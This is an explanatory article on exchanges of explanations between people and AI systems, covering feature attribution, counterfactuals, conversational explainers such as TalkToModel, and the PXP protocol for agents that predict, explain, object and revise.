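# Exchanging explanations between people and AI agents

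## Explanations as an exchange, and the methods they draw on

An explanation exchange is an interaction in which at least one party gives reasons for a prediction, decision or action, and another party can question those reasons, reject them or build on them. The parties may be people or AI systems, and either counts as an "agent" if it predicts, decides or acts and can give reasons. Research on explaining AI systems (explainable AI, or XAI) has mostly aimed to produce a single finished explanation that a person reads but cannot question. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) says that designers still usually show users an explanation, and that the two sides rarely build one together. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) traces a move towards interactive systems such as TalkToModel, which translates a user's questions into analyses of a model.

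Explanations can go in four directions. The familiar one is from machine to person, as when a loan applicant asks a bank's system why it turned her down, learns that her income counted against her, and asks whether a longer credit history would have helped. Explanations go from person to machine when a doctor tells an image classifier that it reached the right diagnosis from the wrong part of the scan, and the correction is used in the classifier's training. *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (Mestha, Sathyanarayana et al., 2024) describes an exchange in both directions, in which chemists and a language model traded proposals for synthesising drug molecules, with reasons attached, and each side could accept, dispute or revise. Machines can also explain themselves to other machines, as in multi-agent debate, where several language models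 answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again.

An exchange of explanations might make the system more transparent, or it might improve how well people and machines then perform, which researchers measure by accuracy, cost or success at a task. Either benefit can occur without the other. A doctor may diagnose better with a system that she understands no better than before, and an applicant may understand a lending model very well and still pick a bad loan.

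### Four terms, and two ways to fail

"Transparency" has no settled meaning in this literature. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021), in *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*, collected published definitions of transparency, interpretability, explainability and understandability, and found that at least one definition of each referred to how well people understand the system. It is more useful to define transparency as the degree to which a person can correctly tell what a system does, why it does it, and what it will do next, because an experimenter can check this. These three parts come from an earlier framework that Verhagen and colleagues discuss. The definition requires the person to be correct because an explanation can leave someone confident and wrong.

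The person comes away with a mental model, a working picture of how the other party thinks and behaves. An applicant who believes that the bank's system ignores her age has a mental model of it, whether or not she is right. One way to test a mental model is simulatability, which is how well someone who has seen an explanation can predict the system's output on new inputs. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output.

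An explanation can be easy to understand and unfaithful. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, had a program learn rules for finding a faulty gate in an electrical circuit. Language models then put the rules into plain English, and three language models, two of which had also written explanations, scored the results for accuracy, helpfulness and level of detail, among other things. One task was to divide the possible fault locations into two groups. For that task, some high-scoring explanations left out the structure of the circuit altogether, which the authors call a critical error. A learner who followed such a text would have learned a different strategy from the program's. The researchers caught the error because they checked the top quarter of the explanations by hand. (The high scores came from models, so they are only indirect evidence of how the texts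 would strike a person.)

An explanation can also fail in the opposite way, by being faithful but useless to the person who receives it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a case from Austria, where a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient. The court held that the firm responsible must describe the procedure it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm, however faithful, would not be enough.

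### The established methods

Exchanges need material, and much of it comes from methods that researchers first built for one-off explanations.

Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known version, SHAP. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members according to what each one adds. For example, a lending model might use two features, income and credit history. For one applicant, the model's score is 0.50 with neither feature known, 0.60 with only income, 0.70 with only credit history and 0.90 with both. The amount income adds depends on the order in which the features become known, so the Shapley value averages over the orders.

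| Order | Income adds | Credit history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| Credit history first | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Income gets 0.15 and credit history 0.25, and together they make up the whole rise of 0.40. For *n* features, with *v(S)* standing for the score when only the features in the set *S* are known, the value of feature *i* is

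$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one attribution of this additive kind has a certain set of desirable properties, including that the numbers add up to the output. Calculating it takes a lot of computation, since twenty features already make more than a million subsets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the general-purpose approximations assume that the model is linear and that features are independent of one another, which income and credit history are unlikely to be.

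The input is one case and a model that the software can query many times, and the output is a list of numbers. In the example, the features are worth 0.10 and 0.20 on their own, and a further 0.10 appears only when both are known. The Shapley value splits that extra 0.10 evenly, so the list doesn't show that it came from the combination. A second model with scores of 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90, where the two features add up without any extra, would produce exactly the same attribution. The applicant also can't work out from the list how much more she would have to earn. Sometimes the numbers raise another question. *The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) shows SHAP applied to a program that sorts texts by topic, and the word that contributed most to the label "miscellaneous" was "different". A reader would want to ask why, but the chart provides no way to get an answer.

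A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have changed the output. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), an applicant who earned £30,000 was refused a loan but would have got it on £45,000. Here too the input is one case and a model to query, but the output is a second, imaginary case, ideally as close as possible to the real one. Nobody has to look inside the model or know what causes what in the world. This suits a person who wants to contest a decision or do better next time, and the European court similarly suggested that a firm could tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. But many counterfactuals are true at once. Wachter and colleagues point out that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, because people cannot change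 some variables, and they recommend offering several counterfactuals. Somebody still has to choose which ones, and the applicant knows better than the bank whether she could more easily change her job or wait two years. A counterfactual also doesn't explain why the model draws its line at £45,000, or show whether it should.

An engineer can also explain a model by fitting a surrogate to its outputs on many inputs. The surrogate is a small, readable model, such as a decision tree or a short list of rules. It gives the reader a general picture, which a single attribution or counterfactual cannot, but that picture may not match how the original model works. If a tree agrees with the lending model on 95 applicants in 100, its reasons are wrong for the other five, and even where the two agree, they may have reached the same output for different reasons. Trees are not always readable either. *Beneficial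 and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) describes an early program that learned decision trees for chess endgames, but the trees were so complex that chess experts struggled to follow them. LIME, a popular method, fits a simple linear model around only one case, so its output is again a feature attribution.

Probing and mechanistic interpretability examine a model's internal workings. A neural network turns its input into an output through layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. To probe it, a researcher records the activations for many inputs and trains a small classifier to read some property from them, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out whether it does by working out which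 internal parts produce a behaviour and how. A common step is to run the network on two inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. If the output changes, that is evidence that those parts matter for it. The result is an account of a mechanism, written for specialists and often covering one narrow behaviour, so it would not help an applicant who wants to know what to do about her loan.

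In chain of thought, a language model writes out its reasoning before its answer, and readers can follow the steps without special tools. A self-explanation is similar, but the model may give it after the answer, as its own account of why it answered or acted as it did. Both are written in the language people use to explain things to each other, so they are the obvious material for an exchange. However, the text alone cannot show whether it is faithful, because a model can write plausible steps towards an answer that it reached in another way. The other methods have an advantage here because they examine the model without its cooperation (inspective interpretability) and do not rely on its own account.

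### Why make it an exchange?

The fullest argument comes from research on how people explain things to one another. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on the subject from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller complained that most work in explainable AI relied on the researchers' own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Three of the survey's findings are relevant to exchange.

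People's why-questions are contrastive. Someone who asks why an event happened nearly always wants to know why it happened instead of another event they expected, which they often don't mention. In Miller's running example, a person asks an imaginary arthropod classifier why it labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle. The answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. If the person had asked "instead of an octopus?", the number of legs would not have helped, and the right answer would have been that the system classifies only arthropods. Contrast also makes explaining easier, because the explainer needs to understand only the difference between the two cases, not the remaining causes (*Explainable AI*, 2017). In the Shapley example, the method sets the contrast by comparing the applicant with a case in which nothing is known, although she may have had in mind a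 colleague on the same salary who got the loan.

Explanations are also selective. People pick one or two causes of an event, influenced by cognitive biases, and don't expect the complete cause, which could run back indefinitely. Explanations are social too, because the explainer passes on knowledge in a conversation and fits it to what they think the other person already believes. Miller therefore distinguishes the explanation itself, which is the product, from the mental work of finding it and the social process of conveying it. The established methods deliver the product but leave the social process to whoever reads the chart.

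The evidence concerns people explaining everyday events to other people. Applying it to AI rests partly on the argument that people attribute human traits to artificial agents and so will expect the same kind of explanation from them. That seems plausible, but it has to be tested in experiments with users. Selecting causes can also conflict with faithfulness, because a system that mentions only the cause its user finds natural may satisfy the user but give a lopsided account of what it did.

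In the handbook *Social Explainable AI*, Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues (2026) argue that developers of explainable AI largely ignore its social side. They want more than good answers to contrastive questions. They want both partners to build an explanation step by step, each contributing to it and adapting to the other. This approach rests on the idea of co-construction, in which the partners even decide together what needs explaining. Suppose a system recommends an unusual combination of training courses to a man looking for work. He might want grounds for rejecting the advice, or he might accept it and want to know where to enrol. He may not know which until he has heard a little about the jobs the courses lead to, and then his question changes. A designer could not have written the right explanation in advance, because what needed explaining was not yet settled.

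If that is right, a system that answers every question correctly can still fail if it never checks how the person understood the answers. According to *Explanation Navigator*, most evaluations of interactive systems test whether users understand the model better, and few test whether users misread the explanations. Still, co-construction is mainly a framework for research, and it probably fits some situations better than others. The customer with the €10 phone contract already knew what needed explaining. People in that position have a more basic complaint. Kary Främling, one of the handbook's editors, says in Umeå University's *Umeå researchers take the lead in developing more understandable AI systems* that current explanations mainly suit professionals, and that people whose loan applications fail have no way to make sense of them.

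In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, sorted machine learning into three classes. A weak learner gets better at predicting as it receives more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbolic form. An ultra-strong learner also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than they would have by studying the data alone. *Learning to Play* (2026) places AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, in the weak class. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes that the ultra-strong class makes explanation an empirical question, since the test is whether people can use what they were told.

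One group studies examples alone, and a similar group also receives the machine's explanation. Both groups are then tested on new cases, and the effect of the explanation is the second group's mean score minus the first's. This is close to a test of simulatability, except that it scores people on getting the task right rather than on predicting what the system would do, including its mistakes.

Explanations can also make people perform worse. In 2020, Ai and colleagues taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses, using strategies that a program had learned and could state as rules. Short rules that were easy to carry out helped, but people given rules that were too complex or required too many mental steps did significantly worse than those given no explanation. In the 2025 trial with circuits, Ai and colleagues analysed 144 people, of whom 40 learned unaided, 62 read explanations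 written by language models and 42 read short ones written by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on two related puzzles. Among the 56 people who had started well, the expert texts gave a clear advantage on circuits and the language models' texts gave none, although language models acting as judges had rated the latter as better. This subgroup finding is tentative because the analysis was exploratory, the subgroup was small and the language models date from early 2025. The learners saw feedback on their answers but received a fixed text, so the trial does not show whether being able to ask questions would have helped them.

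Mestha and colleagues point out that Michie's scheme covers communication from machine to human but not the reverse, in which the person explains and the machine has to use the explanation.

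## Conversations that answer questions about a model

In the simplest exchange of explanations, a person asks a question and a machine answers it. For example, a loan applicant types a question, and a program selects an established method that can answer it, runs that method on the bank's model and replies in ordinary language. This program is usually separate from the model it explains, so the conversation can be fluent even when the model outputs only a score.

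### From question to method

The program first works out from the sentence what the person wants to know and which case, feature or change they mean. It then matches the request to an information need. For a single decision, the four common needs are why the model gave this result, why it didn't give another, what it would do with a different input, and how to get another result. Each need has a suitable method, which the program calls with the details it has collected. If a detail is missing, the program searches the earlier conversation or asks the person. It then puts the result into words and keeps the question and answer as context for the rest of the conversation.

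The applicant from the Shapley example had a score of 0.90. We assume here that this score is her estimated risk of not repaying, that the bank refuses anyone above 0.60, and that she earns £30,000 and has three years of credit history. She might ask the following over four turns.

| What she asks | Information need | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the bank refused her | Why | Feature attribution | Credit history adds 0.25 to her risk and income adds 0.15, from a starting point of 0.50 |
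| Why a colleague on the same salary got a loan and she didn't | Why not | Feature attribution, starting from the colleague | The colleague's risk is 0.55, and credit history accounts for the whole difference of 0.35 |
| What would happen if she earned £35,000 | What if | Running the model again on the changed input | Her risk falls to 0.80, which is still too high |
| How she could get the loan without a pay rise | How to get another result | Counterfactual search, with income held fixed | With five years of credit history her risk would be 0.58, and she would get the loan |

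To answer the question about the colleague, the program replaces the neutral starting point with the colleague's record. The two incomes are equal, so income contributes nothing.

She would probably type her last question as "and without a pay rise?", which makes sense only in context. The program has to infer that she is asking about herself, not the colleague, and that her salary is still £30,000, not the £35,000 she has just tried out. If it used the wrong salary, it could understate how long a credit history she needs.

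### Menus, parsers and language models

With a fixed menu, a person picks a question from a list or clicks through a dashboard. The program can't misinterpret the question, but the person has to know which item answers it and where to find that item. An intermediate design accepts typed questions but relies on phrases and reply templates that its designers wrote in advance. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an earlier system called XAgent as an example and rates it as weak at using context.

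*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents the best-known system with a trained parser. TalkToModel is built for models that work on tables of data, and its parser is a language model that translates each question into a small programming language. If a user asks what would happen to the predictions for patients over 30 if their body mass index rose by ten, the parser should produce three operations: select the patients over 30, raise the index by ten, and predict. Two other operations retrieve the last selection and the last analysis, so the user can ask a follow-up question about "them". TalkToModel generates the parser's training data, typically 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and translations, by filling templates with the feature names from a dataset. Its replies also come from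 templates.

For a "why" question, TalkToModel runs SHAP and several versions of LIME, and keeps the attribution that does best on a test of faithfulness. The test adds random noise to the features that an attribution ranks highest and measures how far the model's output moves:

$$\text{Faith} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl|f(x) - f(x + \epsilon_n \odot m_k)\bigr|$$

Here *f(x)* is the model's output for the case, *m<sub>k</sub>* picks out the top *k* features, *ε<sub>n</sub>* is the noise and *K* is half the number of features, rounded down. The loan model has two features, so *K* is 1, and a ranking that puts credit history first wins if nudging credit history moves the score more than nudging income does. The test is biased toward attributions that describe how the model reacts to small changes near the case. A Shapley value instead describes how far a feature has moved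 the score from its starting point, which can be a long way even when small changes to that feature have little effect.

The parser was the weak part of TalkToModel. Slack and colleagues had crowd workers reword test questions, and the best parser got the operations exactly right for 64% of them on credit data, 66% on data about reoffending and 77% on diabetes data. For combinations of operations that were missing from its training, its accuracy was between 24% and 51%. Users still did well in a study with 45 health workers and 13 machine learning professionals, who each answered five questions about a diabetes model with TalkToModel and five with a dashboard. The health workers answered 86% of the questions with TalkToModel and got 92% of those right. With the dashboard, they answered 75% and got 66% of those right. Nearly half of their mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions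 about the most important features for one patient, which required them to find the right tab, select the patient and sort the features. All the questions were about facts, such as how many people the model wrongly predicted to be free of diabetes, so the study doesn't show whether TalkToModel would help people make better decisions about patients.

The newer design gives the parser's job to a general language model that can call tools. Developers write a description of each explanation method, with its purpose and the inputs it needs, and the language model chooses one, fills in the details and words the reply. Nguyen and colleagues wrote eleven such descriptions. Besides the four needs above, they cover the model's overall behaviour, its accuracy, its training data and which changes would leave the result as it is. The language model needed no further training, and it picked the right function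 for 86% of single questions and for 92.5% and 96% of questions in two sets of longer conversations. (Another language model wrote those conversations, and there were only eight of them.)

They then replaced only the conversational part of TalkToModel with this design. Thirty lay people used both versions, and accuracy rose from 59% to 92%, with about half as many turns per correct answer. Since both versions used the same explanation methods, the gain came entirely from handling the conversation better. TalkToModel's 59% is well below the 79% or so that the health workers scored in the original study, counting unanswered questions as wrong. The new tasks deliberately included questions that took several turns, which probably explains part of the drop.

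The language model should get its numbers from a tool rather than produce them itself. It hasn't run the bank's model, so if it wrote, without calling a tool, that income added 0.15, the figure would be a plausible guess based on text about loans, and readers couldn't tell from the sentence. *Show Me How* (2025) warns that conversational agents are prone to such invention, known as hallucination. A tool gets the figure by running the bank's model, and an auditor can repeat the run to check it. *Explanation Navigator* therefore describes a strict split in which the language model selects the method while ordinary code calculates the values and draws the charts.

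*KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) applies the design to the internals of language models. A user uploads a model and asks about it in a chat. Another language model rephrases the request, and a router sends it to whichever of four specialised agents has the most similar description. Two agents examine the uploaded model's internals. BertViz draws its attention, which is how heavily it weighs each word when processing another, and TransformerLens analyses its activations layer by layer. Of the other two agents, one searches the research literature and one measures bias. In the worked example, a user asks how a model treats the word "she". The chat's language model writes a sentence in which Maria went to the library because she needed a book, and TransformerLens computes the attention for it. When the user then asks about gender bias, the system classifies this as a new task,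 runs the uploaded model on prompts from a standard dataset and scores the output.

This spares the user from writing code, which is a barrier in mechanistic interpretability. But the user in the example sees only one invented sentence, and an attention map does not show that the attention affected the output. A newcomer, unlike a specialist, would have to learn this from the chat's language model. Prasai and colleagues present KnowThyself as a demonstration and do not report a test with users.

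### What people do when they explain

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, started from conversations instead of methods. They collected 398 explanation dialogues, 313 of them between people, from journalists' interviews, Reddit question-and-answer sessions, Supreme Court transcripts and chatbot logs. They labelled each stretch of text by hand and worked out which conversational moves follow which.

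In the resulting model, a dialogue usually opens with a question. The explainer either gives an explanation or asks what the questioner means. The questioner can then acknowledge the explanation, which may end the dialogue, or ask a follow-up, which leads to further explanation of the same topic. The questioner can also object, which starts an argument within the explanation. Both sides can then concede, counter or explain further before they return to the explanation or stop. A question on a new topic starts a new dialogue.

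Madumal and colleagues tested the model with Ticket to Ride, a game about building railway routes. An assistant predicted an opponent's plans from his game moves and eye movements, and a hidden researcher put the predictions into words, following the model's rules. In one dialogue, the assistant expected the opponent to build from Pittsburgh to Houston. The player objected that the opponent was going to El Paso, and the assistant conceded and described a route there. Of 101 dialogues with 14 players, 96 fitted the model. The other five did not fit because players combined steps in the dialogue, for example by starting an argument straight after a follow-up question. Since the researcher was already following the rules, the test shows only that what the players said mostly fitted them too. It did not measure whether anyone understood more.

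The question-answering systems cover most of these moves. Programs can ask for a missing detail, just as the explainers asked what the questioner meant. But none of TalkToModel's operations or the eleven functions in *SimXAI* handles an objection, such as an applicant's reply that the bank's record of her credit history is wrong. Madumal and colleagues found arguments in every type of conversation between people except the Reddit sessions, but hardly any in conversations with chatbots, perhaps because people had learned that arguing with a chatbot didn't help.

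### Where it goes wrong

The program can match a question to the wrong method. *Explanation Navigator* checked 100 user questions and found that the language model had chosen the right tool for 83. These mistakes are hard to spot because the reply may be a correct answer to a different question. For example, an applicant who asks which factor matters most, meaning in her own case, could be told which factor matters most across all applicants. The tool descriptions in Explanation Navigator include a warning about this confusion. A simple safeguard is to repeat in every reply whom and what it covers, as TalkToModel's templates do.

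A fabricated answer is worse, and calling tools does not rule it out. The language model still writes the final sentence, and in tests by Nguyen and colleagues, 6% to 9% of replies were not fully supported by the tool's output. Their procedure also lets the language model answer without calling a tool. They tested only one small language model, so a stronger one may well make fewer errors. Asking again doesn't help much, because a user who keeps asking until an answer sounds right will accept any plausible one.

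Without a tool, even an answer that sounds very good may not be based on how the model produced its output. *Explanations as Dialogues* describes a traveller who asks a chatbot why it recommended a destination. The chatbot replies that it favoured parks suitable for families because he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. He did mention both, but he cannot tell whether they affected the recommendation or whether the chatbot came up with the reason afterwards.

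A person can also come away with a false belief even when the program makes no mistakes. *Explanation Navigator* reports interviews with nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. They considered the case of Alex, who had applied for a higher credit limit and scored 31 when he needed 50. They saw three explanations, one at a time: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how his score would change if one feature varied while the others stayed fixed (individual conditional expectation, or ICE). After each, the interviewer asked which features had mattered most, whether a feature had raised or lowered his score, what would happen if that feature increased, and what Alex could change to reach 50. No single explanation contained enough information to answer all four questions.

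People read correctly what an explanation showed, but then drew conclusions it didn't support. All nine ranked the features by the steepness or shape of the ICE curves, although a curve shows how the score responds to changes in a feature, not how much its current value contributed. Seven assumed that the features in the smallest counterfactual change were the most important ones. Four thought a negative contribution in the SHAP chart showed which way to change the feature. Likewise, the 0.25 for the loan applicant's credit history does not show that a fourth year would lower her risk. The researchers call such explanations "leaky" because reading them correctly depends on details of how they were built, which they don't show.

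Showing the interviewees all three explanations side by side didn't fix this. They tended to stick with a favourite and treat the others as confirmation. One interviewee read the SHAP chart and still believed that the features in the counterfactual were the important ones, because nobody had said why that inference was wrong. The interviewees then used a tool-calling chatbot, which could supply the explanation that answered their question.

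The researchers' remedy adds a check before the usual routing. The system works out what the person wants to know and compares that with notes on the explanation on the screen, which record its purpose, how it works and which conclusions it doesn't support. If the explanation can answer the question, the system answers. Otherwise, it tells the person why not and then supplies an explanation that can. The idea comes from research on teaching, where correcting a misconception works better if the teacher names the error, says why it is wrong and offers a replacement.

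In an online study, 316 people saw either SHAP charts or ICE curves. One group had only the chart with a short note. Another could also ask a chatbot that pointed out the chart's limits, and a third had the full system, which also supplied the missing explanation. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, with no access to the chatbot. Six of the questions could not be answered from the chart, and the correct response was to say so. The table gives the share of those six that people got right.

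| Explanation | Chart only | Chatbot that states limits | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

These gains are large, and people answered without help. With the full system, they also did better on questions that the chart could answer (80% against 68% for SHAP), so they hadn't just learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything. But the instructions told people with a chatbot to look for what the chart could and could not show, and suggested questions about its limits, so some of the improvement may come from the instructions and the extra time. The online study also had no group whose chatbot found the right explanation without mentioning limits. The claim that routing alone is not enough therefore rests on the nine interviews.

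Even with the full system, people missed more than a third of the limits. The system also depends on people asking questions, and the study required them to ask several about each practice applicant. If an applicant at home glances at a chart, wrongly decides that she knows what to change and closes the page without asking anything, the system can't detect her mistake.

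## Protocols in which both sides explain, object and revise

A loan applicant who thinks the bank has her credit history wrong needs to be able to object as well as get answers, and the bank's system needs some way to respond. One approach is to fix a protocol that sets which messages each side may send and when, and to include objections and changes of mind among those messages. Researchers can then also count each kind of message in a session's log. Researchers have worked out two such protocols in detail. In PXP, each message carries a tag that shows how it responds to the previous one. In an argumentative exchange, the two sides reveal arguments about a claim until they take the same side or have nothing left to add.

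### Four possible replies

PXP stands for "predict and explain". Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) designed it for two agents who discuss one case, such as an X-ray image, and describe it in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*. Each agent must be able to make a prediction, explain it and learn from what the other side sends. It must also judge whether two predictions match and whether two explanations agree. The tests for this depend on the subject. Two numbers might match if they are close enough, and two logical rules might agree if they are equivalent. Explanations in ordinary language have no ready-made test, and Baskar and colleagues suggest that developers may have to train a model to judge whether they agree.

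Every message contains a tag and the sender's prediction and explanation. Special tags open and close the session. In between, the receiver compares the message with its own prediction and explanation, then chooses one of four tags.

| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictions match** | Ratify | Revise or refute |
| **Predictions don't match** | Revise or refute | Reject |

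When the two sides agree on the prediction but not the explanation, or the reverse, the receiver adds the other side's prediction and explanation to its data, updates its model of the problem and produces a new prediction and explanation. If both now agree with the message, it sends "revise". Otherwise, it sends "refute", along with its own prediction and explanation.

When the two sides disagree on both the prediction and its explanation, the receiver rejects the message without trying to learn from it. Under this harsh rule, a radiologist who sees pneumonia in the left lung when the machine reported Covid in the right would have to reject the machine's first message, even though a second might have resolved the disagreement.

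Either side can close the session after any message, but neither has to, so the two could refute each other forever. Baskar and colleagues therefore allow replies to repeat the tag of the message they answer, as when one refutation follows another, at most *k* times. They prove that every session then ends if the two sides are compatible, meaning that they always make the same judgment about whether two predictions match and whether two explanations agree.

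Compatibility is a demanding requirement for a radiologist and a classifier. A party that revises now agrees with the message it received. A compatible partner judges agreement in the same way, so it can only ratify the revision or close the session. Yet in some of Baskar and colleagues' own illustrations, people refute a revision and then get another one. That can happen only if the two sides judge agreement differently, and the proof doesn't apply to such pairs. In practice, a developer can limit the total number of messages.

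The four tags also have to cover quite different moves. An agent may open the session with a question, leaving its own prediction and explanation blank. Because a blank matches nothing, the reply carries the tag "refute" under the rules, even if it only answers the question. Baskar and colleagues prove that, with one loop left out, every conversation in Madumal and colleagues' model of explanation dialogues has a counterpart in PXP of the same length or shorter. But a reader could not tell from the tags alone whether someone had answered a question or disagreed.

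### Intelligible to whom?

Baskar and colleagues define intelligibility using only the tags. A session is one-way intelligible for a party if that party ratifies or revises at least once and never rejects, and two-way intelligible if this holds for both parties. The person's tags are therefore evidence about whether the machine's messages made sense to her, and the machine's tags about whether it could use hers.

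Strong and ultra-strong intelligibility adapt Michie's idea of a machine that teaches people. A machine is strongly intelligible for a person if every session between them is one-way intelligible for the person. It is ultra-strongly intelligible if the person also revises in at least one session. Revising shows that what the machine sent changed her mind, while ratifying shows only that she accepted it. The same tests apply to a single session and to the machine's side of it.

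Suppose a machine opens a session by diagnosing pneumonia from a cloudy patch in the left lung. The radiologist also sees pneumonia, but the patch that convinces her is in the right lung. They agree on the prediction but not the explanation, and she has no reason to change her reading, so she refutes. The machine learns from her message, and its new explanation names the right lung, so it revises. She now agrees with both parts and ratifies. The machine's answer is the same as hers, so it ratifies too, and the session ends.

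The radiologist sent the tags "refute" and "ratify". After opening the session, the machine sent "revise" and "ratify". The session is two-way intelligible because each side sent at least one tag that counts toward intelligibility and neither rejected anything. It is ultra-strong only for the machine, because only the machine revised. The term "two-way" can obscure the fact that the radiologist taught the machine something but learned nothing about pneumonia herself.

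Baskar and colleagues apply their definitions to several imaginary machines, and some of the verdicts are surprising.

| What happens | One-way intelligible for the person? | For the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| The machine guesses correctly but explains with gibberish; the person refutes and leaves | No | No |
| The machine keeps revising, its explanations remain gibberish, and the person keeps refuting | No | Yes |
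| The machine never revises, and the two sides refute each other until someone stops | No | No |
| The machine opens, the person revises, and the machine ratifies | Yes | Yes |
| The machine sends something the person can't follow at all, and she rejects it | No | No |

In the second row, the machine responds to the person's explanations with nothing but gibberish, yet the explanations still count as intelligible to it. The tag "revise" shows that the machine changed something, but whether it changed the right thing depends on who judges agreement.

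Baskar and colleagues list six informal principles of intelligibility, three for each direction of explanation. Under these principles, an explanation is intelligible to its recipient if the recipient ratifies it, refutes it or performs better because of it. But their formal definition leaves out refutation, because a tag alone can't show whether someone refuted a mathematical proof after finding a mistake or because they couldn't follow it.

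One of Baskar and colleagues' own case studies shows a drawback of this choice. In an earlier experiment, a senior radiologist had assessed a program that looked for Covid in X-ray images and explained each result with a short list of findings. Baskar and colleagues translated the assessments of 30 images into tags. The radiologist ratified 17, refuted 11 and rejected two, so only the 17 count as intelligible. In one case, the radiologist objected that the explanation left out a cloudy area in the upper right lung that was consistent with Covid. A radiologist who can name the missing finding has surely understood the explanation, but the definition groups that image with the two rejections.

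### Older systems, translated into tags

The best evidence that this kind of exchange can be useful comes from PEIRS, a program much older than PXP. It dates from the early 1990s and interpreted laboratory results for a chemical pathologist. For each report, it showed its conclusion and the sequence of rules that led to it. The pathologist either accepted both or refuted them and supplied a correction. After a correction, the program had to add or change a rule to fit it. In PXP's terms, each correction is a session in which the machine opens, the person refutes, the machine revises and the person ratifies.

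PEIRS started with about 200 rules. Over about 120 working days, a pathologist with no programming skills added all the others, bringing the total to 950. In routine use it interpreted around 500 reports a day, and it reached the right conclusion for the right reasons about 92% of the time. By 2013 a commercial successor had about 3,000 rules and had interpreted reports for about seven million patients. It remained in use until October 2022.

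That record is hard to dismiss, but it has no comparison group. The program might have learned just as well, or needed many more corrections, if the pathologist had corrected only its conclusions without seeing any rules. The teaching also went in one direction, because the procedure had no step in which the pathologist revised their own views.

With other systems, the translation into tags involves more guesswork. ACUITY is a program that proposes rules for recognising malware, and a security expert can accept, rebut or restrict each rule. In two logged sessions, the expert objected, the program revised and the expert then left. The expert may have been satisfied or may have given up, so Baskar and colleagues list both readings. The sessions are two-way intelligible only if the expert was satisfied.

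In one drug-design study, people could give explanations to the machine, but it could not give any back. Researchers gave chemical knowledge, written as logical statements, to two kinds of neural network and tested them on 73 datasets. Adding the statements improved the performance of one kind on 71 datasets and the other on 63. Baskar and colleagues count each improvement as a revision, and so consider the chemists' knowledge intelligible to the machine. The resulting models were not intelligible to the chemists, as the original researchers had already acknowledged.

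In the rules of PXP, "revise" means that one party came to agree with the other, but in the drug design case it means that the machine's predictions got better. To prove that the tags fit the six informal principles, Baskar and colleagues assume that whoever revises towards the other side also performs better. That assumption is safe if the other side is right. They also prove that if one party has the correct answer from an infallible source, and a session between compatible parties ends in full agreement, then both have the correct answer. This proof also assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Without an infallible source, the two sides may agree on the same wrong answer, and the session will still be two-way intelligible.

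### Trials with a language model

Mestha and colleagues implemented PXP with a language model on one side. According to *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of the protocols that AI agents use to communicate, the two sides exchange messages only through a scheduler. The scheduler requests a message from one side, stores it in a shared database, and includes it as context when requesting the next message from the other side.

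Mestha and colleagues tried PXP on diagnosis in radiology and on working out how to synthesise drugs. According to *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025), the experiments showed that PXP can capture both one-way and two-way intelligibility when people work with a language model.

How much such a result means depends on who or what checks the model's answers. In their system, a language model proposes answers, and the tester can be a human expert or a stand-in, such as a database. A session with a database can show that the model changed its answer to match the stored one, but not that a person learned anything. Something also has to judge whether two explanations in ordinary language agree. If that judge were another language model and it was too lenient, more sessions would end in agreement. Leniency is a real concern because language models in Ai and colleagues' trial preferred explanations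 that taught people less.

Sessions with a chemist can be more informative, because a chemist is free to change her mind. If she sends "revise", that suggests the machine taught her something. If she never does, the tags don't show why. She may know more than the model about the molecule and have nothing to learn from it, she may have picked up ideas without registering a revision, or she may be reluctant to concede a point to a machine.

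A language model can also change its answer simply because somebody objected, and its "revise" would look the same in the log as that of a model that had understood the objection. The assumption that whoever revises also performs better therefore needs a separate check, for example against answers known to be correct.

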